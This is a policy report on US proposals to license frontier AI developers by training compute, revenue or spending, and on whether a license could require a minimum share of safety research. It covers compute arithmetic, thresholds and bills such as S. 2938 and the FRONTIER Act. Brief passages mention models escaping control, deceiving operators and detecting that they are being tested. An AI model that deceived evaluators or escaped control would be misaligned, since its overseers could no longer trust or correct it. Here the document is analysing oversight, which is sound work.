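# Licensing frontier AI by training compute, and whether a license could require safety research

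## What a license does and what a safety research share is

A license is permission from a public authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids. In the United States, radio stations and nuclear power plants operate under federal licenses. Since 2023, legislators, academics and some AI executives have proposed that developers of frontier models should need one too. Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models that rank among the most capable of their time, and their developers are the companies that train them. Most US texts identify a frontier model at least partly by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and usually set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

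Several researchers have separately proposed that developers devote a minimum share of their research resources to safety. Safety research aims to make AI models less likely to cause harm and to find out how dangerous they are. It competes for chips, money and staff with capability research, which makes models more powerful. Could a government make a minimum share of safety research a condition of a license, and would the condition produce the safety research that its supporters want?

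### Licensing and lighter forms of control

Governments can monitor or restrict a developer without licensing it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares several of the options for AI. The example of Larkfield, an invented developer about to train a new frontier model, shows how they differ.

Under a registration rule, Larkfield files the model's size, design and training data with an agency and starts work. The agency now knows the model exists but has made no decision about it. Guha and colleagues liken registration to checking a box.

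A disclosure duty requires Larkfield to publish or report certain facts, such as how it manages risk and what serious incidents have occurred. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws. A law that only requires disclosure does not stop Larkfield from releasing a model that officials consider dangerous, as long as it makes the required disclosures.

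Government evaluators might also test the model before release and give Larkfield the results, but let the company decide whether to release it. A federal executive order set up such a voluntary scheme in June 2026. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order, under its express terms, cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

A power to block or recall goes further. Larkfield can still begin without approval, but the government can order it to stop or to withdraw a model already on the market. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a power to block unsafe models in September 2026. With such a power, Larkfield may proceed until officials act, and the officials have to make the case against the model. If a license is required, Larkfield has to wait for approval and show why the model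 should be allowed.

A statute's name for a requirement is a poor guide to which of these it is. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but only after weighing their costs and benefits, so Guha and colleagues count this as licensing in practice. They add that a disclosure duty can work like a ban if it is expensive enough to comply with. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, defines "license" broadly, to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission". The practical test is whether Larkfield may lawfully go ahead before an official approves.

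### The five parts of a license regime

Any licensing regime has to specify when a license is required, what an application must contain, what conditions the holder must meet, how renewal works and what sanctions follow a breach.

Larkfield might have to apply for a license when it plans a training run above the compute threshold. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argues that the developer should carry the burden of proof and meet it with a safety case, a structured argument that uses evidence to identify the hazards and show that the risk stays within set limits. Judging such an application is hard. Guha and colleagues point out that a car regulator can model its crash tests on common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Developers also update their models often, so the agency must decide which updates need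 fresh permission. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief on the same research, warns that a new agency and workable criteria could take months or years to set up, and that licensing could entrench the largest firms.

License conditions are duties that the holder must meet to keep the license, on top of the general law. Under Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's 2023 framework, a licensed company would have to run programs for risk management, data governance, testing before deployment and incident reporting, and submit to audits. A requirement to spend money on safety research would be an unusual addition because it measures the company's effort, not whether any given model is safe. This is partly an advantage, since the agency could enforce the requirement without an agreed test for a safe model, although it would need an agreed definition of safety research.

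A license with a fixed term comes up for renewal when the term ends. If Larkfield's license lasts five years, the agency can check the company's record against the license's conditions at the end of the fifth year, then extend the license, extend it with new conditions, or refuse to extend it. If the license has no fixed term, officials who want new conditions must open a proceeding to change them.

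An agency can fine a company, suspend its license or revoke it. Revoking Larkfield's license would cut off every customer who relies on its models, so an agency with no milder penalty could rarely carry out its threat to do so.

### Licenses to train, to release and to operate

A government could require a license to release a model to the public, much like a drug approval, or a license to train one. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, consider a release license closer to existing practice in other high-risk industries, but they doubt it would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm, since someone could steal or leak a model before release. A developer might also use its model only in-house and never release it widely.

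*Certified Safe* (2024) combines approval before training with approval before release. The developer first consults the regulator, and both prepare for a safe and secure training process. Training begins once the regulator has approved the plan. During training, the regulator determines the requirements the finished model must meet, and the developer plans experiments to show that it meets them. A second approval then allows release into a specified setting, with monitoring for incidents as long as the model is in use. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar division in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration issues one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for manufacturing copies of it.

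A license can also cover a company's whole business. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed this in 2023 for dominant technology platforms, whose executives would certify compliance every year. A research spending rule fits most naturally in a company license. Larkfield's safety spending is spread across the whole firm over a year or more, and much of it will not belong to any one model. A regulator could still consider safety spending when licensing a training run, for example by checking what the applicant spent in the previous year, but a developer that trained no new model in a given year would escape the check.

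### The safety research share

The safety research share is the fraction of a developer's research resources that goes to safety research. The resources can be compute, money or labor. A floor is a legal minimum for that fraction.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a reference case in which a developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Serving customers is not research, so the safety research share is 5 out of 55, or about 9%. Suppose the law requires a share of at least one third. The developer could move a little over 13 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety research, or it could move 20 points from customers to safety research. It could also cut capability research from 50 points to 10 and use the freed compute to serve customers, which would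 meet the requirement without any additional safety research. A minimum share therefore does not determine how much safety research the developer does, or whether the compute for it comes from capability research or from customers.

Real figures are scarce. In September 2026 the developer Anthropic released metrics that included how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It also cautioned that the figure does not capture its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*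 (2026). A count of staff or salaries could give a quite different share for the same company. The line between safety and capability work is also unsettled. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider it too fuzzy for an exact classification and would rather miscount safety work as capability work than the reverse.

### Why anyone wants a floor

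The economic argument is that each developer bears the full cost of its safety research while its rivals share the benefit. Suppose Larkfield has four competitors and could spend $10 million on a method for detecting when a model deceives its users. The method would be worth $6 million to each of the five firms, or $30 million in all. Once Larkfield publishes it, or its staff take it to other companies, all five firms have it. Larkfield would have spent $10 million to gain $6 million. Its competitors face the same choice, so no one develops the method. These figures leave out the public, which would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model.

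Racing makes this worse, because chips used for safety research are not advancing the next model. Bengio and colleagues write that until safety research makes more progress, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accept more risk. They cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. This is consistent with their argument, but publication counts leave out unpublished work inside companies. If a floor on safety research applied to all domestic developers, none would lose ground to the others by complying, but it would not bind developers abroad.

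The argument has limits. Developers already have reasons to fund some safety research, since customers want reliable models and some safety methods improve the product. A spending floor also doesn't make firms share their results, so all five could pay for the same project and keep the findings secret. And a shortfall in research that benefits everyone can justify public funding as easily as a mandate. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

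### The numbers proposed so far

The best-known figure comes from a May 2024 article in *Science* by Bengio and colleagues. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The work they include ranges from interpretability (the study of how models work inside) to reducing bias, and they give no calculation to support the fraction. They also urge governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, but they do not connect the license to the budget share.

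In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on aligning superintelligent AI. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller fraction of the company's compute with every later purchase.

Most of the 2026 proposals come from people who want to slow capability research as well as fund safety. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests legal minimums of, for example, 25% of all compute for safety research and 70% for outside customers, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company publishes all code and results from the safety compute, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide what counts as safety research. Publication gives the company little reason to use that compute for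 secret capability work and lets its rivals use the findings.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead cap capability research at, for example, 15% of compute. They count any work that improves capabilities toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would begin with audited reports of how companies use their compute, without a minimum for safety research.

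In the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that the duty start later and rise with capability. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rates 169. The 25% comes from nuclear plants, where safety accounts for perhaps 20–30% of capital costs. The comparison is loose because that money mostly buys equipment to protect against known hazards. In the post, ptd concedes that 25% is too low but defends it as achievable.

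These figures are fractions of different things, so they are hard to compare until they share a denominator.

| Source | Number | Fraction of | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | at least 33% | AI research budgets | not stated (money, not compute) |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% over four years | compute secured by 2023 | not stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | 25%, with 70% for customers | all compute | at least 83% |
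| Larsen and Dean | cap of 15% on capability research | all compute | no floor |
| ptd | 25%, rising later | compute | not stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (actual) | about 6% | research compute | about 6% |

Lifland and colleagues' 25% share is far more demanding than Bengio and colleagues' one-third share when both are converted to shares of research compute. The 25% share would leave capability research with at most a sixth of that compute, while the one-third share would leave it with up to two thirds.

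Lifland and colleagues would have the government impose their minimum directly. The other numbers are appeals, pledges or suggested commitments, not license conditions. Licensing would add a penalty beyond fines for missing a minimum and, if licenses had a fixed term, a regular date for revising it. Revision would matter because nobody has yet derived the right share from evidence about what additional safety research achieves.

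## How training compute decides who needs a license

A license to train must apply before the model exists, so the law needs a trigger that a developer can work out in advance. Larkfield chooses its model's size and the amount of training data before it starts the run, and those two figures give a close estimate of the training compute. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most small companies. It roughly tracks capability too, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. According to Third Way, a US think tank, laws most often define frontier models by training compute.

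California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a yearly review of its definitions. The California Department of Technology lists criteria for the review that would suit any licensing trigger. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. Many developers no longer publish enough detail to calculate it, so Epoch AI often has to infer it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An agency would therefore need access to the developer's own records.

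### Estimating the compute of a training run

The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The standard estimate of its compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Many large models use only some of them for any given token, and the formula counts only those. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which developers divide text.

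The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose Larkfield plans a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of data. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the usual threshold of 10^26. With 45 trillion tokens it would be 1.08 × 10^26, and Larkfield would need a license. The model would reach the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens. A model trained on 41 trillion tokens would be almost as capable as one trained on 42 trillion, so a developer could avoid licensing by stopping just short of the threshold.

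A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take Larkfield about 69 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, but the estimate is based on an assumed 40% of that speed because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. The run would take about 96 days on a cluster of 30,000 H100s, or 29 days on 100,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $140 million, not counting staff, failed runs and earlier experiments.

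That price depends on numerical precision. The legal threshold counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, but 8-bit operations take less time. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov says they run about twice as fast on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 times as fast on the new Rubin generation. A developer that trained at 8-bit precision could therefore reach the threshold for half the money or less.

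### The legal history of 10^26

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI brought the figure into US policy by requiring companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No known model had reached 10^26 at the time. According to Epoch, the first to do so was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

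President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Biden administration had already used its compute threshold to identify "controlled models" in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export control rule (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California put the same threshold into SB 53 later that year. The European Union had set its own threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

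Two federal bills keep the figure but count toward it differently. Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), covers any AI system "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations. The definition doesn't mention fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. If Larkfield pretrained a model with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10^24, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26. The ordinary meaning of "trained" probably covers both stages, but Larkfield could argue that the fine-tuning was a separate act. The bill also covers companies that substantially modify an advanced system, but that clause applies only if the system has already passed the threshold.

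U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) settles most of this. Its compute count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.) The last item is confusing because the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. One of its examples is releasing the model's parameters to the public, which uses no training compute. A Commerce Department official would have to write rules on which changes qualify.

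The bills also differ in who may change the threshold. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition that raises the threshold, lowers it or uses something other than compute, but the definition would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it, after a review at least every two years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan says the adjustments should keep the law aimed at developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would have to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let developers build an equally dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill doesn't allow that.

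California's legislature kept the power to change the definitions in SB 53. Earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general rewrite them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

### How many models exceed the threshold

In May 2025 Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high one of 80. Its main projection for the start of 2030 was over 200. These figures count a base model and everything built on it as one model, so DeepSeek-R1, which was built on DeepSeek-V3, does not count separately. An agency that required new permission for each major update would have many more applications.

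Actual counts are much smaller and older. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models thought to exceed 10^25 FLOP has only two with estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Several others have no numerical estimate. The largest training run Epoch knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. As backslashN reported, the company confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the line, since the disclosure covered only "most" models, so Anthropic would probably still count as a frontier developer under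 the FRONTIER Act. But a rule that licensed each model separately would have missed much of what one of the leading developers released in 2026. If other developers now use as little compute, Epoch's projection of 30 is also too high.

### Efficiency gains

Anthropic's disclosure is the clearest sign that a fixed threshold goes out of date. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that training methods discovered since would cut the requirement to a third. A developer could then train an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for a license. After another threefold gain, it would need only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and would not need a license. These figures are one forum commenter's estimates, but any steady improvement in efficiency would eventually bring the same capability below the threshold.

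The compute used in the largest training runs grows roughly fivefold a year, by Epoch's estimate, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier. No single threshold can keep covering only the few largest runs and also every model above a certain level of danger, because the first would require raising it about fivefold a year and the second would require lowering it as efficiency improved. The FRONTIER Act's criteria refer to danger, but its power to raise the threshold and not lower it suits a law meant to cover only the largest runs.

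Some critics expected compute thresholds to fail for a different reason. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) said that frontier AI laws largely assume that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced models, and cited growing evidence that this approach might be "hitting a wall". Progress in pretraining has since sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to 13 OpenAI models and found that the models' prediction error on a fixed set of the company's code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't show that the threshold works, because better methods can also reduce prediction error without a larger run.

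### Gains that the count misses

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer pass on abilities that took far more compute to create. Suppose Larkfield trains a smaller model, with 100 billion active parameters, on 10 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6% of the 10^26 threshold. If Larkfield's 400-billion-parameter model generated all those tokens, at two operations per active parameter per token, that adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's AI Act would count that compute, since its recitals include the generation of synthetic data, and the total of 1.4 × 10^25 would put the small model over the EU's threshold. It would still be far below 10^26. To cover it, a US law would have to count the compute that trained the larger model or cover distilled models separately. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered them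 separately, if they were distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without a new pretraining run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act counts this compute, but the formula for pretraining understates it, because the model also has to generate the attempts it trains on, which brings the total to about eight operations per active parameter per token. If Larkfield's large model finished pretraining at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, reinforcement learning on 1.25 trillion tokens of attempts would take it to 10^26. Larkfield might reach that point months after the run began, so an application for a license to train would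 have to include any planned reinforcement learning.

Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it do more computation on each question. Caputo describes this shift toward "reasoning" at the time of use, but neither federal bill counts the added computation. Although S. 2938 defines computing power to include resources used to "deploy, and run" models, its threshold applies only to the computing power used to train them. Counting use would be impractical for a license anyway, since the total depends on how many customers a model has and how hard their questions are.

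Splitting a run between companies is a riskier way to avoid a license. Suppose Larkfield pretrains a model to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it to a second company, which adds 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Each company has used less than 10^26 FLOP, but the model's total is 1.06 × 10^26. The FRONTIER Act counts compute by model and includes the original run, so the finished model is probably a frontier model. It is less clear who is responsible for it, because the bill defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, which could mean the second company, Larkfield or both. The bill adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies for its higher tiers, but it has no such rule for compute. A licensing statute could close the gap by requiring the company that takes a model over the threshold to apply for a license, even if another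 company did the earlier training.

### Capability tests and perplexity

The most direct alternative is to license models according to what they can do. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act relies on capability tests. If a small distilled model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, a good test will reveal this regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. But evaluators can only test a model that exists, so a capability trigger suits a license to release better than a license to train. A developer could submit partly trained versions for testing, though by then it would already have begun the training that needs permission. Test results also depend on how hard evaluators try to draw out the model's abilities and on whether the model detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this awareness to increase.

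Pachocki has suggested a measure between compute and capability tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued in November 2026 that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the loss:

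L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token)

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave each one. A lower value means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which is the same uncertainty as a fair coin toss at each token.

Pachocki expects new and unpredictable capabilities to appear as OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on its own test data. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. He proposed these limits as industry commitments, but a statute could also use perplexity to decide who needs a license. This would deal with the efficiency problem because perplexity measures the result of training rather than the compute used. Mowshowitz's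 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a comment that perplexity may not be exactly the right metric for pacing AI, but is much better than compute alone because efficiency accounts for so much of the recent acceleration.

Comparing log-perplexity between companies is harder than comparing it between one company's models, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic, for example, uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their log-perplexities, or average losses per token, are 0.70 and 0.54. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting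 pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

They worry more that developers could game the perplexity limit. A developer could train a highly capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would look incapable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one, and some ordinary changes to training methods also alter the score. They also expect developers to keep finding better methods while the limit is in place and save them for later, so progress would jump if the limit were lifted. Even so, they support the proposal as one part of a wider scheme.

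Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes current models capable. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that a limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the time to find better ways to train models. GPT-4o and o3 are strong evidence that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, since a perplexity threshold would have treated them as nearly the same model. Perplexity is also hard to use as a license trigger because a developer can only forecast it before a run, and a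 run that went better than expected could cross the threshold partway through. An agency might use perplexity to decide when to test a model more closely, but it is a poor sole test of whether training needs permission.

### Revenue and research spending

A law can also base the license requirement on company size, which supporters call entity-based regulation. Several US laws and bills already include a revenue or spending test, usually on top of a compute threshold. National Law Review describes California's test, and the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes the one in a Michigan bill.

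| Law or bill | Revenue | AI spending | Period | Must also have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, large developers | over $500 million | no test | previous calendar year | yes |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | previous 36 months | yes |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | previous 36 months | yes |
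| Michigan House Bill 4668 | no test | at least $100 million, and $5 million on a single model | previous year for the $100 million | no |

Spending is the best of these triggers for a duty that falls on a company's whole research budget. Consider two developers that each spend $3 billion a year on research. One trains a single model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The other trains ten models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, using about eight times as much training compute in total. If the law required only companies with a model above 10^26 FLOP to spend a share of their research budget on safety, the duty would apply only to the first developer. A spending test would cover both, and it is harder to avoid through distillation or more efficient training, because the money counts whatever method it pays for.

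The FRONTIER Act has most of the necessary wording. Its definition of AI-related development expenditures includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether the company books a cost at once or spreads it over several years. Counting affiliates' spending stops a company from avoiding coverage by moving its research into a subsidiary. Using a 36-month total stops a developer from losing coverage after one year of low spending. The definition would still need a rule for valuing a company's own chips and data centers, because a developer that builds its own data centers may record lower costs than one that rents the same capacity.

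Two of the bill's other tests would work badly for a safety research condition. The revenue test would exempt a laboratory that spent billions of dollars of investors' money before it had a product to sell. The compute test would exempt a developer that spent heavily but kept every model below 10^26 FLOP, a realistic possibility given Anthropic's disclosure. The condition could drop both tests and apply to any developer of general-purpose AI that spent at least $1 billion over three years. That would miss a small company with a cheap but dangerous model, but such a company would have little research budget to contribute. A separate license for the model, triggered by compute or capability tests, would address the danger more directly.

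## US bills that would require federal permission for frontier AI

Congress has discussed requiring federal permission for frontier AI since May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the license. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says OpenAI openly advocated licensing that year and describes a later political turn against regulation. Most federal proposals since then have relied on testing, audits and emergency powers instead of licensing developers.

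Blumenthal and Hawley's September 2023 framework would have created an independent body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep its license, a company would have had to maintain programs for risk management, testing and incident reporting. The senators could have added a safety research program to these requirements with little redrafting, because the framework licensed companies and set conditions on how they operated.

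Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower license in April 2024, limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. An agency would have evaluated a model's safeguards before release and decided how widely the developer could share it. A developer might have been allowed to release a low-risk model openly but a riskier one only to vetted customers. In December 2024 the group followed with a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, under which a new Commerce Department office would have reviewed safeguards before deployment. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have recommended to Congress any changes to the definition of a covered model, based on the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks models could pose. The bill lapsed a few weeks later, when that Congress ended.

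In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, announced a stricter model bill for legislators to adopt, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* reproduces the announcement. The bill would have created an agency to sort AI systems by level of concern and require permits for the more dangerous ones.

### S. 2938 and testing before release

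In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would create a testing program at the Department of Energy instead of the licensing body they had proposed earlier. The department would have 90 days after enactment to set it up. A company that began a training run above the threshold would have to join the program before the model was finished, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start such a run.

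Larkfield would hand over the model's code, training data, weights (the parameters it learned in training) and details of its design on request. Government testers would then attack the model's safeguards at least as hard as they expect real attackers to. They would estimate how likely the model is to escape control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or become a weapon for a foreign adversary. The bill's list of incidents also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which would be hard to measure by testing a single model. Afterward, Larkfield would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures.

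Larkfield could then release the model even if the report were damning. The bill bans release only if the developer has failed to take part or has withheld information. It sets no pass mark, so Larkfield would decide whether the model was safe enough to release. The fine for breaking the ban or failing to cooperate is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

That distinction could blur, because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't define when a developer has finished participating. If the department treated an unfinished test as incomplete participation, it could hold up a model for months without finding anything wrong with it. Larkfield might reply that it had joined the program and delivered everything officials asked for, which is all the text requires. A licensing statute usually needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the agency misses it.

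The ban also doesn't cover internal use. S. 2938 defines "deploy" as providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, so Larkfield could use an untested model for its own research while the department examined it.

The bill addresses licensing only as part of a plan for permanent oversight, which the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress within 360 days of enactment. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The Secretary would update it every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalization.

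That plan could recommend a research condition, but Congress would have to enact it. Nobody has derived the right safety research share from evidence, and the test results might help. For example, if every developer's models failed the same tests for deception and no known method fixed the failure, the plan could identify a specific research gap and estimate the cost of filling it.

### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed auditors

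The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo's 2026 *The FRONTIER Act Explained*) contains a true license, but for auditors. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June 2026. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explained that the June draft required neither a license nor a review before release, and gave no agency a veto. The July bill added a power to stop a model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, still describes it as "a visibility bill at heart", though one that now has strong enforcement power.

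The bill's duties increase with a developer's size. Any developer with a model above the compute threshold must publish a report on a new model by its release and report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it follows the framework, and normally report every three months on catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organization to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

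Registration is the part of the bill that most resembles a license for developers. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. It must renew the statement every year, or sooner if its ownership or other reported details change. But the statement covers only the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The bill gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security no power to reject an accurate statement, so Larkfield could train any model it wanted once it had filed and paid.

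The Under Secretary decides whether to license each verification organization. An applicant submits a plan that describes its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would deal with weaknesses it found and how it would keep its methods current with the technology. To grant the license, the Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The bill sets no fixed term for the license, but the Under Secretary must revoke it if, for instance, the organization's methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models the organization verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

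Suppose Larkfield is a very large developer. At least every six months, its verification organization assesses it against the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Larkfield meets the standard if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill gives no method for comparing them. A model might have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. If its benefits to users were far greater than that, it would pass a simple expected-value test, but an organization that gave extra weight to very large losses could conclude that it fails.

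If the organization finds a weakness, it recommends corrective action in a report to both Larkfield and the Under Secretary. Larkfield has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the organization then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Larkfield then sends the Under Secretary a report that includes the opinion. Larkfield can be fined up to $1 million a day if it refuses access or fails to respond, but the section on assessments does not itself require it to carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and these might require it to do so. But the phrase appears in a list of rules for verification organizations, so Larkfield could argue that these rules apply only to them.

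### How an emergency order would stop a model

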